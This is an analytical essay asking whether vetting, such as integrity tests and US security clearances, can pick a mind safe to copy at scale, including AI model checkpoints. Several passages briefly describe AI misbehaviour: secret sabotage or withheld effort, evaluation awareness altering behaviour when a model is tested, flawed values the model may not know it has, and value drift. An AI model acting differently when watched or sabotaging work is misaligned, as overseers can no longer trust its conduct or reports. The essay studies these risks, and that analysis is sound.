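# Can Vetting Identify Minds Whose Dispositions Are Safe to Copy at Scale?

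## What vetting is, and what changes when the vetted mind is copied

Vetting is any procedure for judging in advance how a candidate will behave once trusted. Employers vet with questionnaires and interviews, security agencies with background investigations, and courts with structured ratings of the risk that a defendant will offend again. These methods were developed for people, who each fill one post. An agency that hires 1,000 screened people gets 1,000 different characters, and if a few are thieves, the others can notice and keep the work going. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may instead pick one mind and run a million copies of it. If that mind has a flaw, every copy has it, including any copy whose job is to check the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail together because they share one defect.

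*Trusted Workforce 2.0*, an outline of the US government's current vetting reform program, defines personnel vetting as evaluating whether federal workers are trustworthy enough for their duties, with deeper checks for riskier posts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85% of federal decisions on national security clearances, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). The law treats each of those decisions as a prediction. In the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Blackmun wrote that a clearance is "only an attempt to predict" a person's future behavior and does not judge their character. He also quoted an earlier appeals ruling that called granting or denying clearances "an inexact science at best." The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, described certification under the Energy Department's Human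 Reliability Program in the same terms, even though applicants must already hold, or be able to get, the department's highest clearance.

### The minds a developer might copy

The template is the single mind, human or artificial, from which a developer makes copies. It could conceivably be a living person, copied through an emulation, which is a software model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has built one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that no method had yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single electrical pulses in any animal, even if 90% of the neurons counts as the whole. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain exist, but they use simplified biophysics. Stanford now has a project to build a digital twin of the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect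 over five years, but whether the project is feasible or useful is still an open question (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Proposals to emulate one carefully chosen person therefore depend on technology that may be a long way off.

Demonstrators, by contrast, are already at work today, as people whose recorded behavior or judgments developers use to train a model. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at the AI company Anthropic and helped write its statement of the values it intends for its Claude models, mentions the people who help create training data as one audience for such documents. The developer vets the demonstrators, then copies the model that learned from them rather than the people themselves.

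How much of a person passes into such a model is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, from a simulation, which matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. Training on demonstrators uses far more material than a diary, usually from many people, but that material still consists of outputs.

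The remaining candidate is a checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model responds. Many checkpoints exist. Carlsmith says Anthropic preserves the weights of models that have had significant use inside or outside the company. Anyone with a checkpoint and enough computers can run any number of identical copies.

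Identical copies still run in different circumstances. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that the instances of a model work in separate contexts and share no memory, and that many last only long enough to finish one subtask without knowing what the larger task is. A flaw shared by a million copies may therefore not appear in all of them at once. It appears wherever a copy meets circumstances that bring it out, and a million copies meet a great many circumstances. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the duplication of errors across conversations as one reason why the model should be slow to act on its own judgment.

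### Dispositions, records and trust

A developer wants to know a template's disposition, which is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances have arisen yet. A person may be disposed to take bribes without ever having been offered one, just as a glass is fragile even if nothing has struck it.

Past conduct is evidence about a disposition, but only for circumstances the person has already faced. Reputation is less direct evidence, because it consists of what other people believe about that conduct. Stated values are what a candidate reports, and the report can be a lie or an honest mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own model. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior may not always match the ideals in the document, and that a model could come out of training with flawed values without being aware of it.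 Ability is different from disposition, since a locksmith's skill at opening his neighbors' doors has no bearing on whether he would open them.

Official vetting tends to mix conduct, dispositions and abilities. The US government's personnel vetting doctrine (Federal Register, 2021) calls for evaluating "conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, and reliability." Conduct is a matter of record, but investigators have to infer integrity and loyalty, which are dispositions, and judgment is at least partly an ability. The Supreme Court allowed that an agency may refuse a clearance for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives living in a hostile country, because the agency must also predict what a person might do under pressure. A clearance decision is therefore a prediction about a person's disposition and circumstances together, and only the disposition carries over when a mind is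 copied into new surroundings.

A payroll clerk might work for twenty years without wrongdoing, knowing that every payment needs a second signature, but start stealing within a month if she were given sole control of the account. Her clean record would be accurate even though her disposition was bad.

Thomas Egan, the man in the Supreme Court case, could be an example of the opposite. He worked as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy proposed to deny him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearms convictions that he had left off his application, and his own account of past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had given him no trouble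 for three years. His supervisors supplied favorable material. The Navy still denied the clearance, and he lost his job because every post at the base required one. Nobody knows how he would have behaved with a clearance, but if he would have guarded the submarines' secrets for the rest of his career, then he had a good disposition despite his bad record. The Navy's refusal would then be a false positive, meaning that the procedure marked a trustworthy candidate as a risk. Even so, the Navy might have been right to refuse on what it knew, because an agency may grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security. Such a rule allows some false positives for the sake of safety.

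Trustworthiness, for the purpose of choosing a template, means not misusing the trust one receives, including when nobody is watching. This narrow standard does not require kindness or brilliance, and it allows open refusal. An employee who refuses an order has not misused anyone's trust, but one who pretends to comply and quietly spoils the work has. Askell and colleagues set a similar standard. They permit Claude to act as a conscientious objector but rule out sabotage and secretly withheld effort, and they ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it.

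The clause about being unobserved matters because people often behave well for reasons outside themselves. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing a model with a senior professional, since society gives professionals discretion partly because it can sue them, dismiss them or take away their licenses, and a model faces none of that. If such accountability kept some vetted employees honest, their good behavior shows less about their dispositions than it seems to. A related difficulty with models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

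### Measuring a vetting procedure

To test whether a procedure works, researchers compare its scores with a criterion, the later outcome they want to predict. In security work, the criterion might be a recorded violation. In ordinary employment, it is often counterproductive work behavior, meaning conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or unexcused absence. The validity coefficient is the correlation between score and criterion, from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

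As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply for a position of trust and 50 of them would misuse it. The base rate, the share of a population that would commit the misconduct in question, is then 5%. Suppose also that the vetting procedure flags 60% of those 50 and, by mistake, 20% of the other 950.

| | Would misuse trust | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a risk | 30 | 190 | 220 |
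| Passed | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The procedure also flagged 190 trustworthy people, and these false positives outnumber the 30 correct catches by more than six to one. Of the 780 who passed, 20 would still misuse their position. The residual risk, which is the probability that a candidate who passed will misbehave, is therefore 20 divided by 780, or about 2.6%. The agency can expect roughly 26 bad hires in every 1,000 people it takes from this group, while a developer who copies one of them faces a 2.6% chance that every copy is bad.

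The validity coefficient for this table is 0.21, calculated by multiplying the two correct cells (30 × 760), subtracting the product of the two wrong ones (190 × 20), and dividing by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. The coefficient does not measure the residual risk, and it can look worse when that risk improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants would misuse their position and the procedure's error rates for both groups stay the same, the coefficient drops to 0.10, but the residual risk also drops, to 0.5%, because fewer of the applicants would misuse their position. A developer who wants to know the residual risk of a new kind of mind therefore needs a base rate for minds of that kind, and there may be no population to take it from.

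The table sorts people by what they would do, which investigators never see. Investigators see recorded misconduct, which leaves out people who were never caught and people who, like the payroll clerk, never had the chance to commit any.

### The argument for relying on vetting

The case for choosing a template by vetting and then trusting its copies can be put as five premises:

1. Vetting scores predict later misconduct.
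2. They predict it well enough to leave the chosen candidate's residual risk low.
3. The disposition holds in the conditions the copies will face.
4. The remaining error is tolerable when multiplied.
5. The copy keeps the original's disposition.

If all five premises are true, a developer who vets carefully can rely on the result. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a procedure with a coefficient of 0.21 has some predictive power, so it satisfies premise 1, but it may still leave far too much risk to satisfy premise 2.

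Premise 3 is not a truism, because a disposition is lasting by definition but can still be narrow. Someone may be reliably honest with cash but careless with secrets, or honest only while the stakes are small. This matters for copies, which may work unobserved and with more power than any employee ever held. Copies may also undergo value drift, a change in a mind's aims or loyalties after its vetting, and an earlier test score gives no protection against that.

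Premise 4 requires that an error be tolerable, which depends on how much harm a bad template could do and what other safeguards could limit it. Under the federal doctrine, vetting is one of several ways to manage human risk, alongside drug testing and insider-threat programs. Anthropic likewise wants people to keep the ability to correct a model whose values turn out badly. Someone who rejects the five-premise argument can therefore keep vetting, but not on the assumption that vetting alone is enough.

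Which premises are hardest to establish depends on the candidate. A faithful emulation would satisfy premise 5 almost by definition, but Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave aside whether an emulation would preserve personality. For demonstrators, premise 5 is the hard one, because a model trained on what they did may not learn why they did it. Copies of a checkpoint are identical to it unless someone trains them further, and the hard premises there are the first two. Employers have long records of what people did after passing a test, but the record for AI models is short, and Askell and colleagues grant that humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough for people to trust its judgment.

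## How well integrity tests predict misconduct

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers give job applicants to predict theft and other counterproductive work behavior. In well over a hundred studies, researchers have compared the scores with later conduct or with what people admit to, so the tests are a good check on the first premise, that vetting scores predict misconduct. The premise holds up, but how strongly the scores predict misconduct is much less certain, and the estimate can change threefold depending on who reports it.

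### The two kinds of test

According to *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used integrity tests, mostly to hire retail clerks, convenience store employees and people in similar jobs. Interest in the tests had grown after a 1988 federal law stopped most private employers from using polygraphs.

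Overt tests use direct questions about honesty. OTA's examples include "How easy is it to get away with stealing?" and "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a guide for employers, includes a question about the dollar value of the supplies applicants take home each month beyond what the job requires. *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, by the psychologist Paul Sackett, describes other questions about how common applicants think theft is and how harshly they think employers should punish it. The idea is that people who see theft as normal, easy and forgivable are more likely to steal.

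Personality-based tests use questions that hide the test's purpose, such as "How often do you blush?" or whether it is true that "you would never talk back to a boss or a teacher." Some publishers choose these questions to measure a trait, such as dependability or impulse control. A publisher can also choose them purely by trial and error, keeping only the questions whose answers correlated with later misconduct, without needing a theory of why they did.

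The publisher or employer scores either kind of test with a key that turns answers into a number. Publishers then usually convert the number into a risk category or a verdict such as "recommend" or "not acceptable." In the research OTA reviewed, 30% to 60% of test-takers fell below the cutoff. Publishers have tended to keep their keys secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the tests.

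### The 1993 estimates and how the corrections work

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 validity coefficients covering 576,460 data points in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). Of these coefficients, 222 concerned job performance and 443 concerned counterproductive behavior. Many came from test publishers' unpublished files. The full results had appeared a year earlier in their report for the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992).

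For job performance, the average correlation was 0.34 after statistical corrections. It was 0.41 in the studies closest to real hiring, where researchers tested applicants and later collected supervisors' ratings of their work. The raw correlation in those studies was 0.25. Two corrections raised it to 0.41, and much of the later argument was about them.

Supervisors' ratings are noisy. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and noise in a criterion lowers its correlation with everything else. Ones and colleagues took the reliability of the ratings to be 0.52, which means roughly that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers would correlate at 0.52. To estimate how well the test would predict a noise-free rating, one divides the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability:

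0.25 ÷ √0.52 = 0.347

The other correction is for range restriction. Researchers can only compare test scores with job performance for people who got the job, and those people's scores usually vary less than the scores of everyone who applied. A narrower spread makes a correlation smaller, much as height would seem less important in basketball to someone who had only watched professionals. Ones and colleagues found that the spread of scores (the standard deviation) among the people studied was on average 0.81 of the spread among applicants. Calling the inverse of that ratio U, so that U = 1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.235, the standard formula is:

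corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

With r = 0.347, this gives 0.428 ÷ 1.031, or 0.415, close to the published 0.41.

Both corrections are reasonable in principle, since an employer cares about actual performance across all applicants. But their accuracy depends on the estimates of reliability and spread used to make them, and Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had been over-correcting for decades. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* describes this revision. The correction for noise also assumes that errors are random, so it cannot fix a criterion that is wrong in a consistent direction, such as a theft record that omits thieves clever enough to avoid being caught.

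For counterproductive behavior, the average corrected coefficient was 0.47, but the individual results varied so much that the average means little. The coefficient was 0.55 for overt tests and 0.32 for personality-based tests. The most useful figures again come from studies that tested applicants and later measured their behavior using company records or other outside sources. In those studies, the coefficient was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based tests.

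Even these figures are for a broad criterion that mixes theft with lateness, absence, rule-breaking and disciplinary trouble. When the criterion was recorded theft alone, the coefficient for overt tests dropped to 0.13. Ones and colleagues considered whether poor theft records explain the drop. They had no reliability figure for such records, but even a very low reliability of 0.30 would raise the estimate only to 0.20. They suspected that the tests measure general conscientiousness rather than a particular tendency to steal. If that is right, the results are less encouraging for anyone choosing a template than the 0.39 suggests, because a mind that always turns up on time could still misuse its position.

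### The 2012 estimates

Nearly two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) reported lower numbers. It combined 104 studies, including only those that met professional standards for validating tests and that predicted the behavior of individual workers. Test publishers had written about half of them. The average coefficient for job performance was 0.12 before correction and 0.15 after. For counterproductive behavior it was 0.26 before and 0.32 after, and for turnover it was close to zero.

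| Corrected validity coefficient | 1992 report | 2012 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behavior, all studies | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Counterproductive behavior, self-reported | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behavior, other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (other people's reports), 0.15 (employee records) |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the 2012 figures are corrected only for noisy criteria. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had little data on range restriction, but when they tried correcting for it, the job performance figure rose only from 0.15 to 0.18.

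They also split the job performance results by who wrote the study. The corrected coefficient was 0.27 for studies by test publishers and 0.12 for all others. This gap drew a lot of attention because publishers have an obvious interest in a high number.

### Who reports the misconduct

The 2012 results differ most by how misconduct was measured. The same sort of test appears to predict misconduct fairly well (0.42) when workers report their own and poorly (0.15) when the information comes from employee records, though neither figure can be taken at face value.

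The same person fills in both the integrity test and the self-report of misconduct, so the correlation between them partly measures how candid people are. Suppose an applicant who has stolen from two previous employers gives spotless answers on the test, then says on a second form that he has never stolen anything. In the data, he looks like an honest man whom the test correctly passed. A worker who admits on the test that she is sometimes tempted, and on the form that she once took a stapler, also looks like a success for the test. OTA noticed the same problem and pointed out that admitting to a past wrong is itself an honest act.

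Timing makes this worse. Among the overt-test studies that Ones and colleagues collected, all those that used admissions gathered them at about the same time as the test scores, so they did not test whether the scores predict later misconduct. In one group of these studies, covering 27,887 current employees, the corrected coefficient was 0.99. It is more likely that two questionnaires filled in by the same people agreed with each other than that a questionnaire about attitudes measures misconduct almost perfectly.

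Ones and colleagues partly defend self-reports. They cite research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behavior, and they note that company records are seriously flawed too, because most thieves are never caught. OTA describes a survey of more than 9,000 employees in which 35% of those in retail admitted to some offense against their employer's property. Most of that was misuse of staff discounts, but 6.6% said they had taken merchandise. In the largest of the five theft studies that OTA examined, the employer caught 2.4% of its workers.

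Undetected misconduct can greatly lower a validity coefficient. In the earlier table of invented applicants, 50 out of 1,000 would misuse their position, and the procedure flagged 30 of those 50. Suppose the agency hires all 1,000 and catches one in five of the offenders, regardless of their scores. Its records show 10 offenders, 6 of whom the procedure had flagged. The coefficient falls from 0.21 to 0.09, even though the procedure is just as accurate as before.

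If getting caught had nothing to do with the test score, the true coefficient would be higher than 0.15. But OTA warns that the two may be connected, because the people who do best on the test may also be the best at avoiding detection. Suppose the agency in the example catches all 30 offenders who had failed and none of the 20 who had passed. The coefficient rises to 0.33, and the records show no offenders among the people who passed. Overestimating the test is the more worrying error for someone choosing a mind to copy, since the candidate to fear most is one who can fool both the test and the people who keep the records.

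Some criteria are doubtful for simpler reasons. OTA mentions a study of volunteers who rang bells to collect money for the Salvation Army, in which the researchers treated differences in the amounts they brought in as evidence of theft. Some volunteers may have brought in less because passersby gave less where they stood.

### The dispute between the two teams

The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the 2012 meta-analysis together with two critiques, a reply and an outside commentary. Test publishers and their allies wrote one critique, and the 1993 team wrote the other. The dispute was over how closely test scores are related to counterproductive behavior and whether publishers' research deserves trust. Nobody argued that the tests were useless, and Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, welcomed the finding that scores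 are "meaningfully related" to such behavior.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, called the new study's database partial. Harris and colleagues objected in particular to the exclusion of laboratory experiments, comparisons between groups such as convicts and job applicants, and studies of whole stores before and after they adopted a test. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that they had asked how well a test predicts what an individual worker does, which such studies cannot answer. Only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded kinds of study gave suspiciously high results, with corrected coefficients of up to 0.80 when the criterion was a polygraph.

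The reply seems right on this point. In 1992 Ones and colleagues themselves wrote that polygraph results, comparisons with criminals and store-level changes are not convincing on their own as evidence that a test works in hiring. For example, OTA describes a study in which inventory losses fell most in the first two months after a company switched from polygraphs to an integrity test. Hardly any of the workforce could have changed that quickly, so something other than better hiring must have caused most of the drop.

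Both critiques also alleged coding errors, and Ones and colleagues said that some of the scales in the new database were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answered that changing the disputed decisions and values would make little or no difference to the results. A reader would have to check the coded studies one by one to settle this.

Harris and colleagues also questioned the correction for noisy criteria, and Ones and colleagues questioned the handling of range restriction. If the raw 2012 correlation for job performance, 0.12, is corrected using the same reliability and spread that turned 0.25 into 0.41, it rises to about 0.20. More generous corrections would therefore close only a small part of the gap, most of which was already present in the raw correlations.

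Ones and colleagues had a better point about how the 2012 study compared subgroups. It split the results by one feature at a time, such as the type of criterion or the author, but these features are related. Overt tests, for example, appear more often in studies that use self-reports, so a simple comparison can make the test look better because of the criterion. Study design had a similar effect in the 1992 results, where overt tests beat personality-based tests by 0.55 to 0.32 overall, but only by 0.39 to 0.29 once the study designs were the same.

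Test publishers report stronger results than other researchers do. Ones and colleagues argued that this does not prove bias, because other explanations are likely. Perhaps publishers tend to study jobs in which the tests work better. Harris and colleagues resented the suggestion that publishers produce biased research. In their 1992 data, Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but a publisher could inflate its results whether or not it published them. With so few independent studies, it is hard to rule out that companies mostly shared their successes, though the evidence does not establish bias.

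The two sides also disagreed about access to studies. Harris and colleagues raised the question of how publishers had provided studies for the analysis, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues described their own attempts to get studies and other information from their critics. The publishers' remaining complaints were mostly about emphasis. They wanted more attention to misconduct and less to job performance. They also wanted more on how employers combine these tests with others, how well the tests resist faking, how applicants react, and how the tests benefit business and minority applicants. These may be good reasons to use a test, but they do not show that the estimate of 0.32 should be higher.

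Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to explain why the two meta-analyses disagreed. They compared the findings from the studies that matter most for hiring, which tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on self-reports. The findings still differed. Sackett and Schmitt thought the choice of studies, the corrections and sampling error were all unlikely explanations. They could not identify the actual cause because neither team had documented every number it used.

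In his summary of the field, Sackett puts the typical correlation at 0.2 to 0.3. That is a reasonable working estimate for misconduct in general, but the estimates for recorded theft are lower.

### Faking

Applicants want the job, and many questions on overt integrity tests have an obvious right answer. *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), therefore advises employers to interpret the results with caution.

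People can fake their answers when they try. Sackett reports that scores improve substantially when researchers tell people to make a good impression. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which researchers went further and taught some participants simple rules for answering, including how to avoid triggering the scales meant to catch liars. It found strong evidence that coaching works on the overt test.

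Real applicants seem to fake less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about two-thirds of non-applicants. Some of that gap could be genuine, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs, but the gaps were also largest on the traits employers like most.

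Even so, faking does not eliminate the tests' predictive power. The coefficients of 0.39 and 0.29 came from real applicants, who had good reason to lie. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the ranking and the correlation stay the same. But people who exaggerate more than others move up the ranking, so the few top scorers can include a disproportionate share of skilled liars even when the correlation across thousands of applicants stays fairly high. This is probably a small problem for an employer filling hundreds of jobs, but a bigger one for someone who wants only the single best scorer.

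Faking can also distort the measure of misconduct that a test is meant to predict. When Ones and colleagues looked at admissions of broad misconduct, the coefficient for overt tests was 0.99 among current employees but 0.46 among applicants. They suggest that applicants are less willing to admit to bad behavior.

Some researchers have tried to make integrity tests harder to fake by disguising them as tests of logic, called conditional reasoning tests. In Sackett's sample item, test-takers read that American cars have become more reliable and choose an explanation. One option is that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars. Another is that they deliberately built bad ones to sell spare parts. The second should appeal to people who tend to see hostility in others and may use that hostility to justify their own misconduct. These tests resist faking only as long as test-takers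 don't work out what they are for. Evaluation awareness poses a similar problem for tests of AI models.

### Honesty-humility and other recent research

Newer research has focused on the traits behind misconduct rather than on commercial tests. Much of it uses HEXACO, a personality model with six broad traits. One of them, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. The older Big Five model has no separate trait for these.

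Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance*, compared the Big Five and HEXACO models and found that honesty-humility had the strongest link to misconduct at work, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness. Pletzer and colleagues (2020) later found that the overall honesty-humility score hides differences among the narrower traits that make it up. A vetting procedure might therefore work better if it measured fairness or greed separately.

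Later studies found similar results. *Impact of Personality and Psychopathy on Deviant Workplace Behaviour* (Miloloža, 2025) surveyed 429 workers in technology companies and universities and found that honesty-humility predicted misconduct against both colleagues and the organization. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis that linked psychopathic traits to more counterproductive behavior and somewhat worse job performance.

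Muller, Hall and Winterberg (2026) studied 11 kinds of misconduct separately, using the scales of Hogan Assessment Systems, a test publisher where two of them work. The scales that best predicted open misconduct and mistreatment of colleagues differed from those that best predicted absenteeism, poor work and wasted time. This fits the older finding that theft and general unreliability are not equally predictable, and is a further reason to doubt that one integrity score can cover every way of abusing trust.

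Honesty-humility is a promising addition, because greed and unfairness are closer to the abuse of trust than lateness is. But in a study like Miloloža's, where workers report both their own personality and their own misconduct, candor can affect both measures, and therefore the correlation between them. People who are low on honesty-humility may also be especially likely to claim to be high on it.

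### Results across a workforce

Sackett's case for integrity tests rests on whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it. A weak test can easily meet that standard, because it does not have to be right about any particular applicant.

The largest theft study in OTA's report shows how. The employer gave 3,790 people an overt test and hired all of them regardless of the result. It later caught 91 for dishonesty, of whom 75 had failed the test and 16 had passed. The validity coefficient, calculated as in the earlier example, is only 0.08. Yet if the company had hired only from the 1,570 people who passed, its rate of caught offenders would have been about 10 per 1,000 instead of 24. For a chain of shops, that is a substantial improvement from a cheap questionnaire. The test's publisher ran the study, and OTA considered the research in this area flawed,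 so there is reason to doubt the exact numbers.

To get this improvement, the company would have had to reject 2,220 people, 2,145 of whom it never caught doing anything wrong. OTA considered this a serious harm, especially since a rejected applicant bears the stigma of failing an honesty test and might fail similar tests elsewhere for the same mistaken reason. It concluded that the research did not support the claim that these tests reliably predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), three psychologists from the testing industry, disputed the report in *Integrity Testing* and said it might mislead businesses and legislators.

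Ones and colleagues also reply that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject some of them anyway, and that any test with some validity will reject fewer honest people than a lottery would. They are right, but in this study the advantage was tiny. The test failed 58.0% of the people the company never caught, and a lottery that rejected the same number of applicants would have turned away 58.6% of them.

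The score predicts poorly whether any one applicant will steal. About 97% of those who failed were never caught stealing, and about 1% of those who passed were caught. A manager who hires from the passing group can expect fewer thieves overall but cannot know whether a particular new cashier is one. The manager can accept this uncertainty because one dishonest cashier among hundreds does limited damage and the next hire is a different person.

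## What background investigations have been shown to predict

A security agency has less room for error than a shop, because a single spy can give away secrets that the agency can never get back. Agencies therefore go beyond questionnaires about attitudes and investigate a candidate's life. These investigations produce far more evidence than integrity tests do, but nobody appears to have published a study comparing their findings with later security violations, though similar studies are common for integrity tests.

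### The steps of a US clearance

The process starts with a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions* (Miller, 2018) lists its 29 sections, whose topics include past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, mental health, arrests, drugs, alcohol and debts. Lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government has begun to replace it with a simpler form but collected only about 300 of the new ones between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming federal vetting.

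Investigators then compare the answers with police, credit, military and medical records, and search FBI files for the applicant's name and fingerprints. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant, neighbors, employers, teachers, former spouses and character references. Some agencies add a polygraph test. *Personnel Security*, a chapter of the 1997 report by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy, describes these steps. Miller wrote two decades later that the process had hardly changed since the Second World War. DCSA now carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

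Applicants are the most productive source of damaging information about themselves. The Moynihan commission cites a 1996 study of cases in which investigators found such information. In 81% of them, the applicant had supplied it on the form or in the interview. Neighbors were among the least useful sources and cost the most to interview. Investigators therefore depend heavily on the applicant's honesty, which they are also trying to assess.

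An official called an adjudicator makes the decision. A 1995 executive order lists ten qualities that a cleared person must have, including loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, notes that an adjudicator can directly verify only one of the ten, US citizenship. For the other nine, adjudicators use 13 guidelines that list which conduct to consider. The table shows how often each guideline came up in the 20,514 appeal decisions that Miller collected. The decisions date from 1996 to 2016 and mostly concern people working for defense contractors.

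| Guideline | Main concern | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Acts against the United States | 0% |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign contacts, property or business | 17.2% |
| C. Foreign preference | Favoring another country | 8.0% |
| D. Sexual behavior | Crime, poor judgment or risk of blackmail | 2.4% |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking | 35.8% |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts, living beyond one's means | 52.3% |
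| G. Alcohol | Excessive drinking | 9.1% |
| H. Drugs | Illegal use | 10.8% |
| I. Psychological conditions | Impaired judgment or reliability | 0.3% |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, including minor ones | 18.1% |
| K. Protected information | Mishandling secrets | 0.3% |
| L. Outside activities | Conflicting jobs | 0.3% |
| M. Computer systems | Breaking the rules for their use | 0.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several guidelines. Money came up in more than half of the appeals and the mishandling of secrets in very few, as one would expect if most applicants have never had secrets to mishandle. Adjudicators have to use other behavior as a substitute for the behavior they care about.

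Adjudicators are supposed to weigh good evidence along with bad, and they usually approve. The Moynihan commission cites a 1993 study in which more than 96% of Defense Department decisions were favorable. Miller's data cover the difficult cases, in which applicants lost about two-thirds of their appeals. Lying hurt applicants the most. In a subset of 5,043 cases, known falsification correlated at −0.42 with winning. This coefficient measures how judges treated applicants who lied, not whether those applicants would have mishandled secrets.

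### The 2009 evidence review

Working for ODNI in 2009, the consultants Jerard Kehoe and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence supporting the guidelines. They sorted the evidence into three levels. Level 1 evidence is about actual security offenses, from minor violations to espionage. Level 2 is about similar behavior, such as counterproductive behavior at an ordinary job. Level 3 covers other relevant facts, such as how well a personality questionnaire predicts bad outcomes in general. By this standard, the research on integrity tests is Level 2 at best.

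The review's main finding was "a paucity of Level 1 evidence." Researchers could produce such evidence by scoring the issues found in many applicants' investigations, waiting several years, and correlating the scores with recorded security violations. ODNI's list of the review's findings includes no such correlation coefficient. The reviewers also found no direct experimental evidence of how much a criminal record raises the risk of a security violation.

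ODNI then relied on two other justifications for a guideline: the accumulated experience of security staff, and what it called axiomatic argument, in which the link between a behavior and a risk is so basic that it needs no data. For example, it seems obvious that someone who owes money to a foreign official is easier to pressure. ODNI concluded that the guidelines were sound but needed some updating.

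That may be true, but adjudicators have little chance to learn from their mistakes. They almost never find out that a refusal was a mistake, and they find out that an approval was a mistake only if someone catches the offender.

Government researchers have more often measured how much damaging information each step of an investigation produces, which is easier. The DCI Security Committee's *Investigative Scope and Adjudicative Procedures Among Intelligence Community Agencies*, a survey of investigations decided in late 1978 and early 1979, aimed primarily to measure this. The study behind the 81% figure is of the same type. Such studies help agencies save money on interviews, but a source can produce a lot of damaging information that is unrelated to future conduct.

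No published study appears to have filled the gap since 2009. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, considered whether the Defense Department should give all applicants psychological tests to prevent insider attacks, meaning deliberate harm by people with authorized access. They found that studies with psychological data on such attackers were still rare, and that most of those worked backwards from known cases. They called large-scale testing premature. They also recommended a review of the classified research, which may contain better evidence. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, studied a different question, what the process is like for applicants.

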